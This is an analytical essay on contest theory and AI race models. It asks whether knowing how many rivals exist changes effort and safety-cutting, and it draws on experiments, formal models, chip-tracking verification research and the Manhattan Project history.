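In a laboratory, researchers can set the prize, the cost of effort and the odds of meeting a rival, and then measure effort directly. Outside the laboratory, as Liu points out, an organiser usually sees contestants' performance but not what they invested. When students in a simple contest of this kind spend twice the predicted amount, the researchers can rule out hidden differences in costs or prize size as the explanation.

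The effect of disclosure in the 2020 experiment came entirely from overspending, so companies might not show it if they calculate more carefully than the participants did. Boosey and colleagues recognise this problem and cite indirect evidence that people compete too much outside the laboratory, such as excessive entry by entrepreneurs. They also mention that 26% of male athletes in the top division of American college sport said their families expected them to turn professional or reach the Olympics, although only about 3% do. That is evidence of unrealistic hopes, but it doesn't show that people spend more when they know how many rivals they have.

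The stakes in the 2020 experiment were also small. Winning a round was worth $2, and only five of the 41 rounds counted towards students' pay. In Wuhan, only one round counted, but its prize was worth about 31 yuan, and the session paid 40 yuan on average. Entrants overspent less in Wuhan, and Stäbler's participants, who also competed for larger prizes, didn't overspend on effort at all. Larger stakes may have made both groups more careful, but the spending limit in Wuhan and the option of sabotage in Stäbler's experiment are equally plausible reasons.

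Field experiments could help. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* combines a laboratory experiment with a field experiment, but it studies how the number of contestants affects effort, rather than how knowing that number affects it.

Participants also had far more information than most contestants do. Following the method of the 2017 experiment, Stäbler told them how likely each number of contestants was, given that they themselves were active, so they didn't have to work out what their own participation implied about the contest's size. They also played many rounds under the same rules, so they could learn from experience, unlike a company in a one-off research race.

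The 2020 experiment came closer to real uncertainty, because students had to estimate how many of the other five would enter. Before the last round, the researchers paid them for correct guesses about how many others would enter and how much those entrants would spend. Their guesses about spending were fairly accurate, but those about entry were not, even in the groups where entrants had seen the true number round after round. Students who disliked unknown odds more didn't spend significantly more or less than the others. But all the students knew they could have at most five rivals, so the experiment can't show what people do when they have no idea how many potential rivals there are.

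## What do models of AI races say about knowing one's rivals?

In the contests discussed so far, effort is a burden to the competitor but does no other harm, and the organiser usually wants more of it. In models of AI races, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and if the winner's system causes a disaster, everyone suffers, including the losers. Someone setting the rules may therefore want less racing, so a disclosure policy that suits an ordinary organiser may be wrong for an AI race.

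Nearly all of these models fix the number of competitors, and the competitors know that number. They may not know how capable their rivals are, how far those rivals have got or whether any have stopped.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

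A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival's AI works. The number η, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When η is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit given up, and winning instead of losing is worth sη. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk of disaster. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of s = μ/(ηn), or full safety if that is more than 1.

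A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(ηn − η + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/η, which is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by undercutting it. In both cases safety is again capped at 1. With μ = 2 and η = 1, the chance of disaster is:

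| Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be hazardous. In their model, the risk is always lowest when nobody knows any capabilities, but it can be higher when teams know only their own capabilities than when all capabilities are public. With two teams, μ = 0.4 and η = 0.5, the risks are 82% and 73% respectively.

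More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If μ is 10 and η is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### How much a small lead matters

The highest score always wins in that model, as in an all-pay auction. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

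exp(m·k₁)/(exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows it approaches a race in which the higher score always wins. The authors expect low decisiveness early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness near the end.

They compare the same three information conditions. Knowing no one's capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own. But whether it is safer to make capabilities public depends on m, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In one of their examples, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

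A smaller case shows where the risk comes from. Let each state be weak (capability 0) or strong (capability 1) with equal odds, and let η = 1. A state's payoff is then its safety times its chance of winning, p. Giving up a unit of safety raises p at the rate m·p(1 − p), so if capabilities are public each state chooses

s = 1/(m(1 − p)), or 1 if that is smaller.

Two equal states each have p = ½ and choose s = 2/m. If a state knows only its own capability, it makes the same calculation using averages over the two possible rivals. The chance of disaster is:

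| States | m = 5, own capability known | m = 5, both known | m = 2, own capability known | m = 2, both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 13% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| One strong, one weak | 17% | 17% | 2% | 8% |
| Both weak | 64% | 60% | 14% | 0% |
| Average | 28% | 38% | 4.5% | 3.9% |

If neither state knows any capabilities, the risk is 22% at m = 5 and zero at m = 2.

At m = 5, disclosure does most of its harm when both states are strong. A strong state that can't see its rival has a good chance of being ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.87. If it sees that the rival is just as strong, it lowers that level to 0.40. A strong state that sees a weak rival is reassured and raises its safety level to 0.98. But the weak state, which gets nothing unless it wins, cuts its own from 0.36 to 0.25, and the two changes cancel out.

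At m = 2, disclosure helps because a weak state that sees that its rival is also weak no longer has to guard against a stronger one. Both states then take full precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up its own missiles in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. This is a good example of a country racing against an imagined lead, but it is weaker evidence for the model, because building more missiles isn't the same as cutting safety, and the paper gives only one example for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private information.

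### From unknown strength to unknown numbers

In a remark that Newsweek published in 1947, Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. For his decision, a German programme too weak to succeed was equivalent to no programme. This suggests that the AI models can be connected to an unknown number of rivals by treating an absent rival as one with no capability.

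Treating an absent rival as one with a capability of 0 is nearly right. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival with a capability of 0 that skips all precautions scores 0, while a team with a capability of 0.5 that takes full precautions scores −0.5 and loses. If η is 1, the team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.5, which it wouldn't do if the rival didn't exist. A rival has the same effect as an absent one only if its capability is −1 or lower. When luck also matters, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, no capability is low enough, because any rival that exists has some chance of winning.

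It is simpler to make the number of teams, K, random. Armstrong and colleagues don't do this, but their reasoning for teams that know no capabilities extends to it. Because capabilities are uniformly distributed, giving up safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount against one rival as against several, and by nothing if there is no rival. The cost of giving up safety depends on the team's chance of winning anyway, which averages 1/E[K] if at least one team is sure to be active. This gives

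s = μ/(η · E[K] · R), or 1 if that is smaller,

where R is the chance that an active team has a rival. If the teams know how many they are, a lone team takes full precautions and k ≥ 2 teams choose μ/(ηk), as before. Here is the chance of disaster when η = 1 and the two possible numbers are equally likely:

| Capability range (μ) | Number of teams | Number disclosed | Number concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
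| 1.2 | 1 or 3 | 30% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 2 or 4 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 or 3 | 35% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 2 or 4 | 66% | 70% |

When there are always at least two teams, disclosing the number of teams, K, is safer than concealing it. Under concealment, safety is proportional to 1/E[K], which is lower than the average of 1/K. When a team might be alone, concealment leads a lone team to cut safety needlessly, but it makes teams with rivals more careful, because each of them might be the only one. With one or three teams, the second effect is larger if μ is above 1.

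Some of the earlier results therefore carry over to AI races. The possibility of being alone still matters most, and variation in a known number of teams still reduces racing on average. With μ = η, the risk when k teams know their number is 1 − 1/k, the same as the share of the prize that k contestants spend in a plain lottery contest. But unlike in the lottery contest, disclosure isn't neutral here. Effort averages out in the lottery contest, whereas the probability of disaster in an AI race depends only on the winner's choice.

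The claim that ignorance is safest doesn't carry over to uncertainty about the number of rivals, because it depends on teams not knowing their own capability. A company that is unsure how many rivals it has still knows a good deal about itself. The effect of disclosing capabilities reverses with decisiveness, but no one has shown that the same is true of disclosing the number of rivals.

There seems to be no published AI race model in which the number of competitors is random. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how a known number of labs affects danger. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and counts only its own share of the damage that its speed might cause. That share of the damage shrinks as labs are added, so each lab races harder, whereas in a lottery contest each contestant's effort falls as contestants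 are added beyond two. Gan's result assumes that the industry's total hazard, for a given share of computing power spent on capability, doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, each may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In its model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. In both models, learning of extra rivals would be bad news for safety. But neither model includes a firm that is unsure how many rivals there are, so neither shows whether it is better for firms to know.

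### A disaster that a rival might cause anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who can each deploy a powerful AI at any time. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but if the system is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss. In the formal model, each player knows everything about the rival, including that it exists, and both know what the prize is worth and how likely a deployed system is to be safe.

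Suppose that deploying costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, each player loses 200 in a disaster, and the winner takes the whole prize, worth V. The expected payoff from deploying first is 0.8V − 40 − 10, where 40 is the expected loss from disaster. A player who waits while the rival deploys gets −40. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so each player prefers to go first whenever V is above 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the upper threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so the region grows.

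The result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Let q be the chance that a rival exists and will deploy if the player waits, and suppose that otherwise the player can avoid the disaster by never deploying. The player then prefers to deploy only if

V > (10 + (1 − q) · 40)/0.8.

The threshold equals Tan's 12.5 at q = 1 and rises to 17.5 at q = 0.9 and 37.5 at q = 0.5. Doubt about the rival makes the decision depend again on how bad a disaster would be, and doubt about the rival's existence has the same effect as doubt about its intentions. A player who is wrongly convinced that there is a rival behaves exactly as it would if the rival existed.

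Tan also considers, informally, what would happen if players could verify each other's progress. A player who could confirm that its rival was years from deploying would have no need to rush. In the example, a player at even odds would deploy for a prize of 50, but one who knew there was no rival would wait. Near the end of the race, though, a player who saw that its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. As a remedy, Tan proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. Because the model doesn't include hidden progress, it can't be used to calculate how much verification would slow the early race or how dangerous the rush at the end would be.

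Uncertainty about the technology can also discourage racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that know the capability gap between them but are unsure whether superintelligence is achievable. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which both prefer to pause, because neither is confident that racing would succeed.

### Not knowing whether a rival has stopped

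A firm may know who its rivals are but not how many of them are racing. This case comes closest to an unknown number of active contestants, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study it with two firms in *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm advances at the same speed until it stops, after which it can't restart. Advancing risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the danger ends only when both have stopped.

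If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, neither goes beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. But if the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues. Suppose the risk of disaster is 2% a month and the rival would stop as soon as it heard. If the news takes six months on average, the chance of disaster before it arrives is 11%, compared with 2% if it takes one month on average. When news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to happen eventually.

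Each firm may also suspect that the other would never stop. If they think this likely enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Faster news can then make immediate stopping unstable, because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes stable again only if news is faster still.

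In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The firms might agree to advance only as fast as safety research does. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a period L, the firm can break the agreement and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. With a delay of six months and g = 0.6, the lead is 2.4 months of work at top speed. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, so restraint is harder to sustain.

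These two papers make a stronger case for transparency than Armstrong and colleagues do, mainly because they address a different question. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety once, so information can't help them reward restraint or punish cheating. When firms can respond to each other over time, they need to see what the others are doing in order to cooperate. A rival that nobody knew about would be left out of that cooperation.

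### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they tied.

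Each Unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, and reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always did. The rival lost nothing from a setback, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that is central to the models.

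Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held up. People didn't choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The rules may explain part of this. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race wins the whole prize instead of half, and the risk of a setback from that choice is only 10% even in the 90% group.

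The result in the title comes from exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rival. When the players were level and both had played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were a little more than half the odds after the rival had played Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After both had played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

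Participants could see their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position in the race, and they knew they had exactly one rival. The strongest effect in the data is a reaction to information they wouldn't have about a hidden rival, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if they had to guess whether anyone else was racing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models play it. The models follow more extreme policies than people do, which is a reason not to substitute them for human participants in a test with hidden rivals.

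## Do the results apply to secret state programmes and stealth AI companies?

Uncertainty about the number of rivals matters most to a competitor who might have none. AI companies already have several visible rivals, so suspecting one more should barely change their effort. The same suspicion can change a government's effort much more if it sees no other rivals.

### What is uncertain in 2026

There seems to be no public evidence that any government is running a secret programme to build the most advanced AI. In the United States, the public debate has been about whether to start one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks (The Washington Times, 2025). TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*,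 from April 2025, treats such a project as not yet started.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national project could gather computing power equal to that of about 27 million H100s, AI chips that Nvidia released in 2022. The estimate is based on pooling America's share of the world's AI chips. A project that took over those chips could not be hidden, so a secret programme would have to be far smaller.

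China develops AI openly, so the uncertainty is about its goals. On one reading, it isn't racing for AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers mostly compete in other ways and talk less about AGI, with exceptions such as the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba.

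On the other reading, AGI is a central goal. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces the idea from a 2017 national plan to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The city of Beijing backed an AGI institute in 2020 and adopted measures that explicitly name AGI in 2023. The evidence about the national government is weaker, because the article counts references to "general large models" and AI agents as commitments to AGI, and those terms would also cover an ordinary chatbot.

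New evidence in 2026 gave more support to the view that Chinese companies are racing. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that a leaked transcript of an investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder was devoted to building AGI. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China’s Embodied AI*, describe a different route to AGI, through robots and drones, which may be why American observers find the race hard to see.

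Official statements can't establish whether a government is racing. In a debate that ChinaTalk staged between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic cites a vice premier's promise that China won't join in unrestrained international competition, and the believer dismisses it as diplomacy. A competitor with one visible rival gains by hiding, so a racing government could make the same promise as a restrained one.

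Some well-funded companies also reveal little. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a model. Project Prometheus, an AI company that Jeff Bezos co-leads, reportedly had $6.2 billion when the press revealed its existence in November 2025. It works on AI for engineering and manufacturing, so it may not be competing for AGI, but it shows that a company can raise billions before most people have heard of it. Once rivals know that such a company exists, they can count it, but they still don't know how much it has achieved.

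### Hidden competitors and unreleased models

If a known company has an unreleased model, the number of competitors stays the same but their strength becomes uncertain. The America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top AI companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026, and says that every such company has them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that critics have called companies' internal use of unreleased models a blind spot in earlier proposals for regulation.

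The results about hidden capability and hidden progress apply most directly to these companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if firms agree to a speed limit of 60% of top speed, one that works at top speed unnoticed for two months gains a lead of 0.8 months of work. A competitor whose existence is secret could build a longer lead, because nobody would be waiting for its next release.

Rivals can regularly see Chinese progress in published models, but this may not last. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leaders of Chinese labs felt no government pressure to stop publishing, even though Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on its most advanced models.

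### What could reveal a large project

Large-scale AI development needs thousands of specialised chips, and these need buildings, electricity and staff. Investigators can look for all of them.

Tracking chips is the most promising way to find hidden projects because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searching for secret data centres.

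From existing records, the research institute Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. This is evidence of a large untracked supply, but not of a secret programme, because ordinary Chinese companies have commercial reasons to buy smuggled chips.

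Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite searches reliable for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a test in which a program classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They can't rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single public analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better and that active concealment is poorly understood.

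Electricity records can narrow the search. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, so investigators with access to the records would have a manageable list. However, some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power, as data centres do.

Public catalogues are much less complete. Epoch AI estimated that its own catalogue covered 10–20% of the computing power in AI clusters in early 2025, with particularly poor coverage of Chinese companies. Suppose someone gives a rival project a 50% chance of existing, and a catalogue would have a 15% chance of listing it if it did. Not finding it there lowers the chance that it exists only to 46%.

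People can reveal secret projects that satellites miss. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at secret projects. There are probably tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for interviewers to cover many of them. Financial rewards might also help. An American programme for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have the right to demand them but have not yet done so.

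Small-scale research is the hardest to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips and is easier to detect.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three of them, whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence, could start with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The other three use security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these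 technologies.

In its scenario *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines the United States and China agreeing to trace chips together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment below the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a passage estimating that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could secretly gather between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The group says its members had different intuitions about this and remain very uncertain.

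If computing power counted as effort in a simple lottery contest, a project with 1.4% of the total would have a 1.4% chance of winning. Better algorithms could raise that chance. Without a deal, a hidden project could also be larger.

### Changing the assumptions one at a time

**Equal competitors.** Detection makes it unlikely that a hidden rival is as strong as a visible one, because the largest projects are the easiest to find. Suppose that a lone incumbent thinks there is an even chance of a hidden rival, and the rival can't spend more than a certain amount without being found. For a prize worth 100:

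| Most the rival can spend | Incumbent's effort | Rival's effort, if it exists | Average total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11.1 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 5 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 1 | 6.6 |

Better detection reduces average total effort, mostly because the rival puts in less. The incumbent tries slightly harder against a rival limited to 12.5 than against an unlimited one, because it now has a better chance of winning. Even a limit of 5 barely reassures it. Showing that any hidden programme must be fairly small may therefore do little to calm a government that fears one.

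**Agreed probabilities.** The disagreement about China shows that real competitors don't share the same odds, let alone the correct ones. Take two potential contestants who are each active with probability q, but who both believe that the other is active with probability b. An active contestant spends Vb/4 if the number is concealed. If it is disclosed, each spends V/4 when both are active and nothing otherwise. It follows that

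average total effort if concealed ÷ average total effort if disclosed = b/q.

Disclosing whether a rival is active does not change average total effort only if rivals correctly estimate the chance that the other is active. If each of two rivals is active 40% of the time but both believe the figure is 80%, average total effort is 16 with concealment and 8 with disclosure. If they underestimate the chance, disclosure raises effort.

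In a larger pool, overestimating the competition can instead lead contestants to spend less. With six potential contestants and a prize of 120, someone who thinks q is 0.771 when it is 0.5 spends 19.9 instead of 23.6. When there are no odds to go by, planning for the worst can likewise raise or lower effort.

The model assumes that competitors choose their effort once, all at the same time. AI projects run for years, so news about rivals can arrive after competitors have spent part of their money, when they can add to their effort but can't take any back. Suppose the lone incumbent has spent 11.1 and the hidden rival, if there is one, has spent 22.2 when both unexpectedly learn the truth. If there is no rival, the incumbent has wasted its 11.1. If there is one, both raise their spending to 25. Average total effort across the two cases is 30.6, compared with 25 if they had known from the start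 and 22.2 if they had never found out.

Competitors who expected the news might wait for it, which would lower the total. Competitors who choose repeatedly can also restrain themselves, but only if they know of each other.

Some governments fear that whoever wins an AGI race could dominate the losers. If the prize is fixed at V and losing to a rival does harm worth L, two potential contestants who can't see each other each spend q(V + L)/4, where q is the probability that the other is competing. Harm as large as the prize therefore doubles their effort, but it has no effect if they are sure that they have no rival.

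The prize may also be smaller than racers think. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment raises a similar doubt in Thompson's article. If the runner-up would still get half the prize, L is −V/2 and effort falls by half. Discovering a rival can also change V, because another country's secret investment is a sign that its experts think AGI is achievable.

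Heavy-tailed luck can make uncertainty raise total effort, but only if a small team is as likely to have a huge breakthrough as a large one. The finding that developers made many advances with very few chips is consistent with that condition. But Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, and that the benefits of several of the most important advances depend on how much computing power a developer uses. In that case effort multiplies the value of a lucky idea, as in the lottery contest, and uncertainty lowers total effort. The evidence on scale favours the second possibility, although it doesn't measure the distribution of luck.

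**No harm to outsiders.** When racing endangers everyone, beliefs about a rival can matter more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice facing two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so news about the rival doesn't affect the decision. They object that racing is much more dangerous than this suggests, even for the winner. Suppose the danger cuts the value of racing from 4 to 2 against a restrained rival, and from 2 to 1 against a racing one. A country should then race only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to race. With these payoffs, a mistaken belief in a secret programme could start a race that neither side wanted.

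### Three kinds of news

The effect of news about a hidden rival depends on how many visible competitors there are. The table shows how much each visible competitor spends in a plain lottery contest for a prize worth 100, if it initially believes there is a 50% chance of one hidden rival.

| What the competitors learn | One visible competitor | Two visible competitors | Five visible competitors |
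|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 11.1 | 23.8 | 15.2 |
| The feared rival is real | 25 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| The feared rival does not exist | 0 | 25 | 16 |
| There are two hidden rivals | 22.2 | 18.8 | 12.2 |

A lone incumbent more than doubles its effort when it learns that a feared rival is real. If two or more competitors are already visible, the same news makes each of them try less hard.

News that the rival doesn't exist has the opposite effects. A lone incumbent stops, while competitors in a larger field try a little harder. This news is rarely certain, because a thorough search might rule out a very large data centre but not a smaller one. Finding a single site, however, can prove that a rival exists.

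Competitors who find more hidden rivals than expected each put in less effort than if they had found only one, but total effort is higher. With five visible competitors, total effort is 83.3 with one hidden rival and 85.7 with two. Gan's model of AI labs suggests that finding the extra rivals is worse for safety than this small increase implies.

A government worried about one foreign programme resembles the lone incumbent if it doesn't count its own country's companies as rivals. A leading AI company is closer to the case in the last column.

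These numbers leave out the possibility of attacks. Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state could strike first merely because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. News that a hidden rival is real could therefore lead to sabotage or war, as well as extra spending.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more transparent race could be safer, because she sees the main danger in a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. Miles Brundage answers that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. The contest results give Kreps some support when the feared rival doesn't exist, since learning this ends a pointless effort. When the rival is real, the results are closer to Brundage's worry, because a lone incumbent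 that learns of it speeds up.

### The American atomic bomb

The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared a German one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The letter led at first to a committee with a small budget. The effort grew much larger after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so fear of a rival was not the only reason for it.

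Germany turned out to be far behind. In 1942 its army gave up on producing a bomb in time for the war, but the Americans didn't know this. In late 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team sent to investigate German research, found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to building one. In April 1945, in the town of Haigerloch, the team found an experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. It also seized most of Germany's remaining uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, then reported that the danger of a German bomb had definitely passed.

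The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, whereas a lone incumbent in a lottery contest would have stopped. The project tested a bomb in July, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, later testified that his staff had never worked harder than in the months after the surrender.

The project continued partly because the bomb was still valuable without a German rival. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The government had also spent most of the money, and the remaining cost was small compared with what a finished bomb might achieve. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the project in late 1944 after hearing that Germany had abandoned its own, recalled in 1985 that many colleagues stayed because they wanted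 to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives or feared for their careers.

The lottery contest also omits the difficulty of the task. A lone contestant in that model wins without trying, but a country with no rivals still had to build the bomb. We can represent the difficulty by adding a fixed weight, a, to the draw, and nobody gets the prize if that weight is drawn. A lone contestant then spends √(aV) − a. With V = 100 and a = 9, this is 21, compared with 24.4 if there is one known rival. In this version, learning that the rival doesn't exist cuts effort by only 14%. A developer has to build AGI whether or not it has rivals, so the prediction that a lone competitor stops is probably wrong for AI too.

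The American atomic bomb project was a hidden competitor. It employed more than 120,000 people at its peak, yet German physicists held by Britain in August 1945 reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. The Soviet Union knew more because it had spies inside the project. According to FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US*, officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 still believed it had escaped foreign espionage. The people running a secret programme can therefore be wrong about who knows of it.

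This case proves that a project can begin because of an exaggerated fear and continue after the fear has gone. As a single case, it can't show how often that happens or which reasons for continuing mattered most. War also made the case unusual. A company that learned in peacetime that its only feared rival didn't exist would have no enemy to use its product against, and its investors might prefer to slow down and save money.
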